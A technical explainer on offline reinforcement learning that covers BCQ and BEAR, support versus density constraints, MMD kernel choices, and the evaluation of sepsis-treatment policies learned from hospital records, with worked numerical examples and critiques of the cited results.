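On the full histories, the constraint adds much less. *RL Unplugged* (Gulcehre, Wang and colleagues, 2020) includes a benchmark built from the data for 46 of the games. BCQ performed at least as well as the best policy in the data, but so did REM and IQN, another algorithm that learns the distribution of returns. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues, 2021) lists median scores of 53.3% for cloning, 86.2% for DQN, 100.8% for IQN, 107.5% for BCQ and 107.9% for REM. The paper's own algorithm, MuZero Unplugged, which plans with a learned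 model of the game and has no policy constraint, reached 265.3%.

Ordinary Q-learning can fail even on this data. The 2022 paper on multi-task data trained one large network to play many games, with and without CQL's penalty. Removing the penalty reduced the average score (over the middle half of the results) from 223% to 188% on six games, and from 114% to 13.5% on 40 games. In the 40-game test, the agent trained without the penalty did worse than random play on many games.

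Agarwal and colleagues also found that a poor choice of algorithm could make offline learning look harder than it is. They reran a version of the final-buffer experiment, in which DDPG had failed on simulated robots, and also tested TD3. Trained offline, TD3 clearly outperformed the DDPG agent that had collected the data and did about as well as BCQ.

Their results relied on scores from actual play to decide when to stop training, because performance began to fall if training went on long enough. Gulcehre and colleagues instead followed D4RL's approach, tuning each algorithm on nine games and applying the same settings to the other 37. DQN's performance dropped significantly, while REM and IQN maintained theirs and surpassed BCQ.

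### Treating sepsis from hospital records

Discrete BCQ has become common in research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because doctors' choices are easy to divide into a short list of doses.

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained discrete BCQ on 18,377 intensive-care stays from the MIMIC-III database. The 25 actions combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A recurrent network summarises the patient's history as the state. The reward is 100 for survival and 0 for death. Unlike the Atari filter, theirs rejects actions whose estimated probability is below an absolute cutoff.

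Most earlier studies divided each stay into four-hour steps, but Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours. They also compared a neural network model of the clinicians' behaviour, trained alongside the Q-function as in the original algorithm, with a fixed nearest-neighbour model, which estimates an action's probability from what clinicians did for similar patients. Policies based on the fixed model were more stable, and those with one-hour or two-hour steps did best overall.

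Finer dose levels allow more precise treatment but leave fewer examples of each action, as *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics with Factored Action Spaces* (2025) notes for the same database. That paper tests versions of BCQ that split the Q-function into parts for the separate components of an action.

### Evaluating a policy nobody has used

Sun and Tang estimated how their policies would perform with weighted importance sampling, a method that *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) also describes as fundamental to this kind of evaluation. It gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. For patient $i$ with return $G_i$, the weight and the estimated value are

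$$w_i = \prod_k \frac{\pi(a_{i,k}|s_{i,k})}{\pi_\beta(a_{i,k}|s_{i,k})}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The product runs over every decision in the patient's stay, so the weights quickly become extreme. Suppose a policy always recommends a treatment that clinicians choose half the time. Over ten decisions, only one patient in 1,024 would have received the recommended treatment every time. Sun and Tang's test set has roughly 2,750 stays, so about three patients would determine the result. Since 94% of patients survive, there is an 83% chance that all three survived, which would give the policy a perfect score of 100 even if its recommendations were poor.

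The effective sample size measures this problem:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all weights are equal and approaches 1 if one patient's weight dominates. In Sun and Tang's validation data, estimated values were close to 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew. The table gives four of their test results. The clinicians' value of 94.09 is the survival rate in percent.

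| Policy's time step | Test data's time step | Behaviour model | Estimated value | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | nearest-neighbour | 95.82 | 93.47–97.90 | 48 |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | nearest-neighbour | 94.92 | 92.53–96.73 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | nearest-neighbour | 94.06 | 92.00–95.71 | 306 |
| 8 hours | 2 hours | neural network | 96.88 | 91.58–99.89 | 2.2 |

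The last policy has the highest estimate but the weakest evidence, equivalent to about two patients. All four intervals include the clinicians' value. Of the 32 policies Sun and Tang selected for testing, only three had an interval entirely above that value.

BCQ's filter helps here because a policy that stays close to the clinicians' choices gives less extreme weights. But this means the evidence is best for the policies that would change treatment least. Lee and colleagues note in their work on diuretics that when a policy differs substantially from clinicians' behaviour, confidence in its evaluation is low. Sun and Tang's learned policies differed substantially from the clinicians', and they acknowledge that this may limit the policies' clinical usefulness.

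The method also depends on the researchers' choices. Calculating the weights requires the clinicians' probabilities, which nobody recorded, so a model has to estimate them. To avoid weights of zero, Sun and Tang evaluated a blend of 90% learned policy and 10% estimated clinician behaviour, so the figures do not describe the learned policy alone. They also set the minimum effective sample size by hand for each time step, which they say could introduce bias. None of these steps corrects for information that doctors used but the database lacks.

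The main alternative, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a new Q-function for the finished policy on the logged data. It needs no weights, but its targets again use the values of actions that the policy would choose and that clinicians may not have taken. The estimates can be implausible. Zhang and colleagues, who used CQL to learn steroid doses for sepsis, reported a value of 1.94 for their policy and 1.84 for clinicians. Their reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 38.6% of the patients died, so the clinicians' average should be about 0.23. A second version of the reward added at most 0.15 a day for up to seven days, which could raise the average only to about 1.3. Either the estimates are too high or the paper does not fully describe the reward. Either way, the 0.10 gap between the policy and the clinicians is hard to interpret as a number of lives saved.

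### Other applications

*Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* applies the continuous version of BCQ to insulin doses for people with type 1 diabetes, using their records of glucose levels, meals and exercise. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* uses CQL instead of BCQ, on the grounds that CQL penalises actions outside the data while still allowing some generalisation.

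Researchers working on industrial control can sometimes avoid off-policy evaluation by testing a policy in a simulator. *Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Supervisory Control of a Full-Scale Anaerobic Digestion Facility* trained BCQ on about 2.7 years of operation generated by a calibrated digital twin (a detailed simulation of the plant) and tested the policy on a further simulated year. The researchers chose BCQ because it directly restricts the controller to the plant's past range of operation, which matters for keeping the process stable. Unlike researchers who study sepsis using hospital records, they could run the policy and observe the results, but those results are only as reliable as the simulation.

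## Why BEAR constrains support and not density

The guarantees for BCQ apply to its tabular form, BCQL, and assume that the learner eventually fits its values exactly, which a neural network never does. Kumar and colleagues therefore analysed a learner that makes some error in every backup and chooses from a restricted set of policies. If the set is too small, it may exclude the best policy, and if it is too large, it allows actions and states that the data barely cover. To balance these two risks, they restricted the policy to actions within the support of the data.

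### Backups restricted to a set of policies

Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies that the learner may consider. The constrained backup is

$$(\mathcal{T}^\Pi Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')\Big]$$

If $\Pi$ contains every policy, the best one always takes the highest-valued action, and the formula becomes the ordinary Q-learning backup. If $\Pi$ contains only the behaviour policy, repeated backups evaluate that policy. BCQL's backup lies between these extremes, with $\Pi$ containing the policies that take only logged actions.

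For any $\Pi$, repeated constrained backups converge to a single Q-function. Kumar and colleagues show this by building a new decision problem in which the agent's "action" is to pick a policy from $\Pi$. The constrained backup is an ordinary Bellman backup in that problem, so the standard convergence result applies.

The limit may still fall short of the true optimal values $Q^*$. The suboptimality constant measures how much a single backup loses, starting from the correct values, because the best policy lies outside $\Pi$:

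$$\alpha(\Pi) = \max_{s,a} \big|\mathcal{T}^\Pi Q^*(s,a) - \mathcal{T}Q^*(s,a)\big|$$

Suppose that in the worst case a transition leads to a state where the best action is worth 10, but the actions chosen by the best policy in $\Pi$ are worth 8 on average. With a discount of 0.99, $\alpha(\Pi)$ is $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$. If $\Pi$ contains an optimal policy, $\alpha(\Pi)$ is zero.

The concentrability coefficient measures how far policies in $\Pi$ can stray from the data. Write $\mu(s)$ for the fraction of the data that comes from state $s$. Let the agent follow any $k$ policies from $\Pi$, one per step, and let $c(k)$ be a number such that its probability of ending in any state $s$ is at most $c(k)\,\mu(s)$. Then

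$$C(\Pi) = (1-\gamma)^2 \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\gamma^{k-1} c(k)$$

The weights add up to 1, so $C(\Pi)$ is a weighted average of the $c(k)$. If a state makes up 0.1% of the data and some policies in $\Pi$ reach it at step five with probability 20%, $c(5)$ is at least 200. If policies in $\Pi$ can reach a state that is missing from the data, $C(\Pi)$ is infinite.

The smallest possible value of $C(\Pi)$ is 1. Kumar and colleagues say it takes this value if one policy generated the data and $\Pi$ contains only that policy, but this also requires the policy to visit the states in the same proportions at every step. A policy that cycles through 100 states in a fixed order, always from the same start, has a coefficient of 100, because each state is 1% of the data but at any step the agent is certain to be in one particular state.

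### The bound on lost return

Let $\delta(s,a)$ be the most by which any constrained backup misses its target at $(s,a)$, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. Theorem 4.1 bounds how far the learned policy $\pi_k$ ends up from the optimum, averaged over starting states:

$$\lim_{k\to\infty} \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[|V^{\pi_k}(s_0) - V^*(s_0)|\big] \le \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, C(\Pi)\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\Big[\max_{\pi\in\Pi} \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,\delta(s,a)\Big] + \frac{\alpha(\Pi)}{1-\gamma}$$

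The part with $C(\Pi)$ accounts for errors that backups spread, and the part with $\alpha(\Pi)$ accounts for the loss from restricting policies to $\Pi$. To bound this loss, let $g$ be the largest gap between the optimal values and the best values attainable within $\Pi$. Each backup shrinks the existing gap by the factor $\gamma$ and adds at most $\alpha(\Pi)$, so $g \le \gamma g + \alpha(\Pi)$, which gives $g \le \alpha(\Pi)/(1-\gamma)$.

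Enlarging $\Pi$ reduces $\alpha(\Pi)$ but increases the effect of errors, because $C(\Pi)$ grows and the maximum over $\pi$ covers more actions, any of which could have a large error.

The theorem's published constant is probably too small, because the proof in the paper's appendix has $2\gamma$ in the error term where the theorem has $\gamma$. Kumar's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning from Static Datasets* (2023), also states the theorem without the 2. The factor of 2 doesn't change the trade-off.

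Kumar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a gridworld. The agent must get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left corner, but the behaviour policy travels to the bottom-right corner, with a little random exploration. They ran Q-learning with three choices of $\Pi$ and mapped the error in the Q-values.

| Policies in the backup | Errors spread by backups | Loss from the restriction |
|---|---|---|
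| All policies | Large errors spread from rarely visited regions into well-covered ones | None |
| A carefully chosen constrained set | Errors stay mostly in the rarely visited region | Minimal |
| The behaviour policy only | Less spreading | Large, because the behaviour policy heads for the wrong corner |

The random exploration is essential because it puts a few examples of the right moves into the data, and a constrained learner can then use those moves even though the behaviour policy rarely does. The comparison shows that a good intermediate set can exist, but the problem is small and the set was carefully chosen.

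### A cutoff on the behaviour probability

Theorem 4.1 holds for any $\Pi$, so it does not say which set to use. Kumar and colleagues chose the policies that never take an action whose probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$ is below a cutoff $\epsilon$:

$$\Pi_\epsilon = \{\pi : \pi(a|s) = 0 \text{ whenever } \pi_\beta(a|s) < \epsilon\}$$

The cutoff has to suit the number of actions. If a state has ten equally likely actions, any cutoff above 0.1 excludes them all.

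Theorem 4.2 bounds the concentrability coefficient of this set:

$$C(\Pi_\epsilon) \le C(\pi_\beta)\Big(1 + \frac{\gamma(1-\epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)\,f(\epsilon)}\Big)$$

Here $f(\epsilon)$ is the data frequency of the rarest state that a policy in $\Pi_\epsilon$ can reach. Every action such a policy can take has probability at least $\epsilon$ under $\pi_\beta$, so the two policies' action probabilities overlap by at least $\epsilon$ in every state and differ by at most $1-\epsilon$. The proof bounds how far this difference can shift the frequencies of states over time, then divides by $f(\epsilon)$ to turn a difference in frequency into a ratio.

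The cutoff therefore controls both sides of the trade-off. Lowering it permits more actions, which reduces $\alpha(\Pi_\epsilon)$, but it also lets the agent reach rarer states, which reduces $f(\epsilon)$ and loosens the bound on $C(\Pi_\epsilon)$.

The numbers are too large for a practical guarantee. With a discount of 0.99, a cutoff of 0.1 and a rarest state that makes up 0.001 of the data, the factor in brackets is

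$$1 + \frac{0.99 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.001} \approx 89{,}000$$

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100. Yet Theorem 4.1 permits a loss of about 8.8 million with this factor, $C(\pi_\beta) = 1$, and a Bellman error of only 0.01 everywhere.

Much of the excess comes from the proof, which bounds the difference between two state frequencies by $0.99 \times 0.9 / 0.01 \approx 89$, though two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. The probability of being in a state is at most 1, and every reachable state has a data frequency of at least $f(\epsilon)$, so $c(k)$ never needs to exceed $1/f(\epsilon)$. In the example, this gives $C(\Pi_\epsilon) \le 1{,}000$ and a permitted loss of 99,000, still about a thousand times the highest possible return. Even the ideal coefficient of 1 would permit a loss of 99.

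Liu and colleagues criticise the theorems on other grounds. The analysis assumes finitely many states, but a robot's states are continuous, and there may be no lower limit on how rare a state can be. They call $f(\epsilon)$ uncontrolled, because the user sets the cutoff but the data determine how rare the rarest state is. They also point out that the loss from $\alpha(\Pi)$ does not shrink as the dataset grows.

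The theorems show what a constraint should balance, but they don't prove that a support constraint beats a density constraint. A set of policies close to $\pi_\beta$ in density has its own $\alpha$ and $C$, and its $C$ may well be lower. The argument for a support constraint depends on how much return a density constraint gives up.

### Ten equally logged actions

Suppose a problem has a single decision and ten actions, one with a reward of 1 and the others with a reward of 0. The behaviour policy chose uniformly at random, so each action appears about equally often in the log, and a large log is enough to identify the rewarded action. A support constraint with a cutoff of 0.1 or less lets the learned policy choose that action every time, for an expected reward of 1.

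The usual density constraint limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the learned policy from the behaviour policy:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi_\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_\beta(a|s)}$$

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A policy that takes the paying action half the time and spreads the rest evenly has a divergence of

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} \approx 0.51 \text{ nats}$$

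No policy within a limit of 0.51 nats can do better. The table gives the best result for other limits.

| Limit on the KL divergence (nats) | Highest probability of the paying action |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.15 | 30% |
| 0.51 | 50% |
| 1.03 | 70% |
| 1.76 | 90% |
| 2.30 | 100% |

The density constraint halves the reward at 0.51 nats, although the data show unambiguously which action is right. Levine and colleagues also use uniformly random data to argue against KL constraints.

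Raising the limit to 2.30 nats would fix this problem, but the same limit usually applies to every state. In a state where an action has a behaviour probability of only 0.1%, it would let the policy take that action up to 43% of the time. A support constraint with a 1% cutoff lets the policy take the rewarding action every time but never the 0.1% action.

*ReFORM* (2026) proves that a KL constraint is more restrictive than a support constraint when the support includes every action with a probability above zero. BEAR's theory uses a positive cutoff instead, so a loose KL constraint can be more permissive than the support constraint on rare actions, which are the dangerous ones.

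Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general cap on what density constraints can achieve. If the KL divergence is at most $2\epsilon$ in every state and rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, then the learned policy's expected return $J(\pi)$ satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi_\beta) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon}$$

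A poor behaviour policy therefore limits the learned one, even if the data contain optimal actions. But the cap is very loose. For the single decision above, where $\gamma = 0$, a KL limit of 0.51 nats gives a cap of 1.11, which is more than the best possible reward, while the exact answer is 0.5. At a discount of 0.99, the cap is uninformative unless the KL limit is below about 0.00005 nats.

### One limit for every state

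In an example from Kumar's blog post, an agent on a line must move right from a start S to a goal G, but between them the behaviour policy moves left 90% of the time. If G is five steps away, a policy that copied the data would go straight there once in 100,000 attempts. A policy with a KL limit of 0.51 nats could move right half the time and go straight there once in 32. As the line gets longer, the chance of reaching G under a tight density constraint tends to zero. A support constraint still recovers the optimal policy, because moving right, at 10% probability, is well within the support.

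Weakening the density constraint causes a different failure. To the left of S, moving right is out-of-distribution, and a weak constraint lets backups use unreliable value estimates for that action. The errors then reach S and can make moving left look better there. No single strength works, because the states between S and G need a weak constraint and the states left of S need a strong one.

In *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in a maze with narrow hallways and wide rooms. Nearly all the logged actions in the hallways head for the goal, while those in the rooms go in many directions, most of them unhelpful. Two methods that keep the policy's distribution near the data, CQL and advantage-weighted regression (a form of cloning that favours actions with better outcomes), got stuck in the rooms, even though the researchers tuned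 each for its best performance in the maze. With weaker constraints, their policies hit the hallway walls. A version of CQL that approximates a support constraint reached the goal 80% of the time.

They also proposed a measure of this unevenness, called differential concentrability:

$$C^\pi_{\text{diff}} = \mathbb{E}_{s_1,s_2}\left[\left(\sqrt{\frac{D(s_1)}{\mu(s_1)}} - \sqrt{\frac{D(s_2)}{\mu(s_2)}}\right)^2\right]$$

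Here $D(s)$ is the divergence between the learned and behaviour policies in state $s$, and the average is over pairs of states that the learned policy visits. Suppose the learned policy divides its time equally between a hallway and a room, each of which supplies half the data. If it copies the behaviour policy in the hallway and always takes an action in the room that the behaviour policy takes 10% of the time, the divergences are 0 and 2.30, and the measure is 2.30. If the divergence is 2.30 in both places, the measure is zero, and one strength of constraint suits both. Singh and colleagues prove that when the measure is large, a density constraint may not be able to improve much on the behaviour policy safely, even at the best strength.

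This narrows the original argument considerably. Density constraints lose return mainly when the behaviour policy is much more variable in some states than in others. Singh and colleagues found that the datasets in the D4RL benchmark are not uneven in this way, which they suggest is why density constraints have outperformed support constraints on it. Their explanation fits the theory, but it also means that the standard benchmark provides little evidence for BEAR's central claim.

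The support constraint is still a common goal. *LASER* (2026), for instance, starts from the requirement that the learned policy stay within the support, and notes that penalties on a statistical distance may either fail to exclude out-of-distribution actions or limit improvement. Mao and colleagues call the support constraint the least restrictive kind of constraint, but stress that enforcing it usually takes an accurate model of the behaviour policy. BEAR instead approximates the constraint by comparing small samples of actions.

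### Errors on rarely logged actions

A support constraint allows the policy to choose an action every time, even if the behaviour policy took it 10% of the time or less. This is safe only if the critic's values for such actions are about as accurate as its values for common ones, which Kumar and colleagues assume. Under this assumption, every policy in $\Pi_\epsilon$ spreads about the same amount of error, so staying closer to the behaviour policy lowers return with no benefit.

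The BEAR paper gives two reasons for constraining support and not density. First, a large neural network can fit its whole training distribution well, so its error at a point should depend mostly on whether the point is in the support and much less on how often it occurs. Second, the learner could give rare and common actions equal weight by dividing each squared error by the behaviour policy's probability for the action.

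The cutoff itself provides some protection. Suppose the critic's average squared Bellman error in a state, weighted by the behaviour policy's probabilities, is 0.01. An action with probability $\epsilon$ cannot have a squared error above $0.01/\epsilon$, or the average would exceed 0.01. With a cutoff of 0.1, the error on any permitted action is at most 0.32, while with a cutoff of 0.001 it could be 3.2. But this calculation needs the true average error, which can be much higher than the training loss if the log has only one or two examples of an action and the network has memorised them.

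The evidence for the assumption is weak. When Kumar and colleagues added the reweighting to BEAR on two tasks with medium-quality data, it helped little. They suspect that such weights have little effect on neural networks trained by gradient descent. BEAR itself uses the ordinary, unweighted loss. In the Atari experiments of Ostrovski and colleagues, a few overrated rare actions were enough to ruin the policy, which also counts against the assumption. A density constraint would have limited how often the policy took those actions.

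A cutoff on action probability also ignores how rare the state is. If a state appears once in the log, its one recorded action has an estimated probability of 100% and passes any cutoff, so a lucky outcome there goes straight into the targets. Liu and colleagues constructed small problems in which BCQL and the tabular form of BEAR fail for this reason. (They regard the two as essentially the same algorithm, with a cutoff above zero for BEAR.)

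Their alternative applies the cutoff to the frequency of each state-action pair and treats the value of any rarer pair as zero, the lowest value possible in their setting. The resulting bound has no $f(\epsilon)$, because it compares the learned policy only with policies that rarely leave the well-covered pairs.

They also tested the idea on Hopper, with 100,000 transitions from a noisy expert like the one in BCQ's imperfect demonstrations. BCQ at first learned a better policy than cloning or unconstrained DDPG, but lost the improvement with further training. A filter that left out the values of the least familiar 2% of states, as measured by a second autoencoder, prevented this decline. The test covered one robot and five random seeds, but because BCQ already restricts actions, the rare states are the likely cause of the decline.

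## The BEAR algorithm and its experiments

BEAR is an actor-critic algorithm, built on TD3 or SAC, that turns the support constraint into a penalty for training a neural network. At each training step, it samples a few actions from the actor and a few from a model of the behaviour policy, and penalises the actor if the two samples differ too much. This comparison needs only samples, so BEAR doesn't have to check whether an action's probability is above a cutoff.

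### One training step

Each step starts with a batch of logged transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. At each next state, the slowly updated target copy of the actor samples several candidate actions, and the target critics score them. A candidate's score is 0.75 times its lowest critic value plus 0.25 times its highest. Every critic then trains on BCQ's target, the reward plus the discounted score of the best candidate. Unlike BCQ, BEAR samples the candidates from the actor and, in its original implementation, uses four critics instead of two. With four critics, the score ignores the two middle values. If the critics value a candidate at 10, 9, 8 and 4, its score is $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 10 = 5.5$, below the average of 7.75.

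This target includes no check on whether a candidate action resembles the data. BCQ draws its candidates from a model of the logged actions, while BEAR relies on the actor having learned to propose only actions like those in the data.

The actor's penalty needs several actions from the behaviour policy for each state, but the dataset usually has only one. Kumar and colleagues therefore fit a model $\hat\pi_\beta$ to the logged actions and sample from it. Their model is a Gaussian whose samples pass through the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. They compare the model's actions with the actor's before applying tanh, because tanh flattens near its limits and the gradients there almost vanish.

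The actor then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\Big[\min_j Q_j(s,a)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\text{MMD}(\hat\pi_\beta(\cdot|s), \pi(\cdot|s))\big] \le 0.05$$

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two samples. Averaging the critics worked about as well as taking their minimum, and better on Walker2d.

In practice, BEAR subtracts $\alpha(\text{MMD} - 0.05)$ from the actor's objective. The multiplier $\alpha$ rises when the average MMD is above 0.05 and falls when it is below. If $\alpha$ is 100, moving from an MMD of 0.05 to 0.25 lowers the objective by 20, so the move is worthwhile only if it raises the critics' Q-value estimate by more than 20. Kumar and colleagues gave the multiplier a learning rate of 0.001 and kept its logarithm between −5 and 10, or $\alpha$ between about 0.007 and 22,000.

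The limit applies to the average MMD over states, whereas a support constraint applies in each state separately. If the MMD is 0.02 in 90% of states, it can be 0.32 in the other 10% without exceeding the limit.

After training, BEAR chooses each action by sampling several from the actor and taking the one with the highest Q-value. Kumar and colleagues found that this worked better than running the actor directly. They also tried relying on sampling alone, without training the actor on Q-values, and got worse policies in some experiments. They argue that the number of samples needed to find a good action grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions.

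The released code, on GitHub as *BEAR (Bootstrapping Error Accumulation Reduction)*, is simpler. It uses two critics and drops the penalty on variance between critics, which had brought no general benefit. The recommended sample size for the MMD is five.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The MMD depends on a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that measures the similarity of two actions. It is 1 for identical actions and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a sample of actions $x$ from one source and a sample $y$ from another,

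$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{xx} - 2\,\bar{k}_{xy} + \bar{k}_{yy}$$

Here $\bar{k}_{xy}$ is the average of $k$ over all pairs with one action from each sample. Each of the other two terms is the average over all pairs within one sample, including each action paired with itself. If the samples are identical, the terms cancel.

Suppose the logged actions in some state are 0 and 1, and the kernel is $e^{-|x-y|}$. The similarity of 0 and 1 is 0.368, so the average similarity within the logged sample is $(1 + 1 + 0.368 + 0.368)/4 = 0.684$.

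- A policy that samples 0 and 1 has a squared MMD of $0.684 - 2 \times 0.684 + 0.684 = 0$.
- A policy that always picks 0 has a similarity of 1 with itself and an average similarity of 0.684 with the logged actions, which gives $1 - 2 \times 0.684 + 0.684 = 0.32$.
- A policy that always picks 0.5 has a similarity of 0.607 with each logged action, which gives $1 - 2 \times 0.607 + 0.684 = 0.47$.

Action 0 is in the data, so a true support constraint would not penalise a policy that always picks it. The MMD penalises that policy two-thirds as much as one that always picks an action absent from the data.

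### The width of the kernel

A kernel's bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Kumar and colleagues preferred a Laplacian kernel, with a bandwidth of 10 for HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper and 20 for Walker2d, though 20 worked for all four. A Laplacian kernel normally uses the plain distance between two actions, but the formula printed in their paper uses the squared distance. They also report that a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 20 did well on near-optimal data. A mixture of bandwidths of 1, 10 and 50 did as well as a single bandwidth, and sometimes better.

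These choices greatly change the penalties. The table repeats the example with logged actions 0 and 1. As in Kumar's published code, the last column applies the threshold of 0.05 to the MMD itself, which is the square root of the formula above.

| Kernel | Squared MMD, always 0 | Squared MMD, always 0.5 | Policies within the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian, bandwidth 1: $e^{-\lvert x-y\rvert}$ | 0.316 | 0.471 | neither |
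| Laplacian, bandwidth 10: $e^{-\lvert x-y\rvert/10}$ | 0.0476 | 0.0500 | neither |
| "Laplacian" as printed, bandwidth 10: $e^{-(x-y)^2/10}$ | 0.0476 | 0.0018 | always 0.5 only |
| Gaussian, bandwidth 20: $e^{-(x-y)^2/800}$ | 0.0006 | 0.0000003 | both |

With a plain distance, widening the kernel almost removes the difference between the two policies. With a squared distance, it reverses the order, and the unlogged action becomes the cheaper one. This happens because a wide squared-distance kernel measures little more than the gap between the averages of the two samples, and 0.5 is exactly the average of 0 and 1. For the Gaussian kernel,

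$$\text{MMD} \approx \frac{|\text{mean}(x) - \text{mean}(y)|}{\sigma}$$

With a threshold of 0.05 and a bandwidth of 20, the averages can therefore differ by up to 1. In the example, the policy could pick the same action every time, as long as that action is between −0.5 and 1.5.

In *BRAC+*, Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021) demonstrated the same failure with a behaviour policy that had 30% of its probability in a peak at −2 and 70% in a peak at 2. As they varied the centre of a narrow Gaussian policy, the MMD was lowest near zero, where there is almost no data. They call their kernel Laplacian, but an unsquared distance would have put the minimum near the larger peak, so they probably used the squared distance.

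The fitted behaviour model can make this worse. A single Gaussian fitted to equal numbers of 0s and 1s is centred on 0.5, so BEAR would treat 0.5 as the most likely action even before computing any MMD. A model that can represent two peaks avoids this problem, and Zhang and colleagues describe BEAR's model as a variational autoencoder like BCQ's.

### Whether a small sample gives a support constraint

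Kumar and colleagues accept that an exact MMD would match the two distributions, including their densities. But they argue that an MMD computed from a few samples cannot detect differences in density, so it mostly compares supports.

They tested this in a simulation by comparing samples from a one-dimensional Gaussian with other samples from the same Gaussian, and with samples from a uniform distribution over roughly the same range. With between one and ten samples, the MMD was slightly lower for the uniform samples than for the other Gaussian samples. Widening the uniform distribution raised the MMD.

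They also adapted an example from the statistics literature. If you draw 25 points from a distribution and then sample five times from those points with replacement, there is a 65% chance that all five draws are different, in which case they have the same distribution as a fresh sample of five from the original distribution.

However, both cases concern distributions that spread over the whole support. A support constraint is most useful when the policy puts all its probability on one good action, and neither case tests that. The example with logged actions 0 and 1 can. If the behaviour policy picks 0 and 1 equally often, and both samples have $n$ actions, the squared MMD is on average

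$$\text{exact value} + \frac{1-\bar{k}_\pi}{n} + \frac{1-\bar{k}_\beta}{n}$$

Here $\bar{k}_\pi$ is the average similarity between two independent actions from the learned policy, and $\bar{k}_\beta$ is the same average for the behaviour policy. The table uses the kernel $e^{-|x-y|}$.

| Actions in each sample | Copy of the behaviour policy | Always 0 | Always 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.787 |
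| 4 | 0.158 | 0.395 | 0.550 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.348 | 0.503 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.316 | 0.471 |

With one action in each sample, copying the behaviour policy and always picking 0 receive the same penalty, as they would under a support constraint. With four, the penalty for always picking 0 is 2.5 times the penalty for copying, and with ten it is 5.5 times. Smaller samples therefore reduce the relative penalty on a policy that always picks one logged action, but at the recommended size BEAR still penalises copying less.

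Small samples also make the threshold hard to meet with some kernels. With the plain-distance kernel of bandwidth 10 and five actions in each sample, a perfect copy of the behaviour policy has an average MMD of about 0.11, more than twice the limit. With the Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 20, however, no mixture of 0 and 1 can exceed the limit. Wu and colleagues found that BEAR almost never satisfied the constraint in practice. The documentation of d3rlpy, a separate implementation, gives the formula without a square root, so the same 0.05 threshold would be equivalent to a limit of 0.22 with the square root.

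A reviewer of the paper by Kumar and colleagues doubted that the MMD constraint matched the paper's definition of the support set, and thought it resembled BCQ's constraint. Levine and colleagues, all of them BEAR authors, later wrote that the MMD still converges to a divergence between distributions, and that the evidence for its resemblance to a support constraint comes from experiments.

### Random, medium and near-optimal data

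Kumar and colleagues tested BEAR on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, a four-legged robot. Each dataset had a million transitions from one of three sources: uniformly random actions, a partly trained SAC policy, or a SAC policy trained until it converged. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds and ran ten evaluation episodes every 1,000 steps.

The experiments compared BEAR with unconstrained TD3, BCQ, behaviour cloning, KL-control and deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which raises the values of logged actions.

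| Data | BEAR | BCQ | TD3 with no constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Consistently above the average return in the data | Poor | Often good |
| Medium | Far better than BCQ and TD3 | Often close to cloning | Poor |
| Near-optimal | Matches the policy that made the data | Good, and close to cloning | Fails |

KL-control usually did no better than cloning on medium data, and DQfD often diverged. BEAR also beat the other methods on medium and random data from Humanoid, a simulated human body that is much harder to control than the other robots.

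These results are good evidence that BEAR works on a wider range of data than the other methods, but weaker evidence that it is the best choice for any particular dataset. TD3 also does well on random data, and cloning does about as well as BEAR on near-optimal data, so BEAR's advantage is mainly on medium data. The same reviewer noted that cloning was very competitive on HalfCheetah and Ant, and asked why BEAR deteriorated on Hopper. Kumar and colleagues also chose some of BEAR's settings separately for Walker2d, but ran BCQ from its official code.

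### Replacing the MMD with a KL constraint

To test the support constraint, Kumar and colleagues replaced the MMD with the KL divergence from the fitted behaviour model and trained on medium data. The KL version learned faster on HalfCheetah but failed badly on Hopper and Walker2d, where its Q-values tended to diverge.

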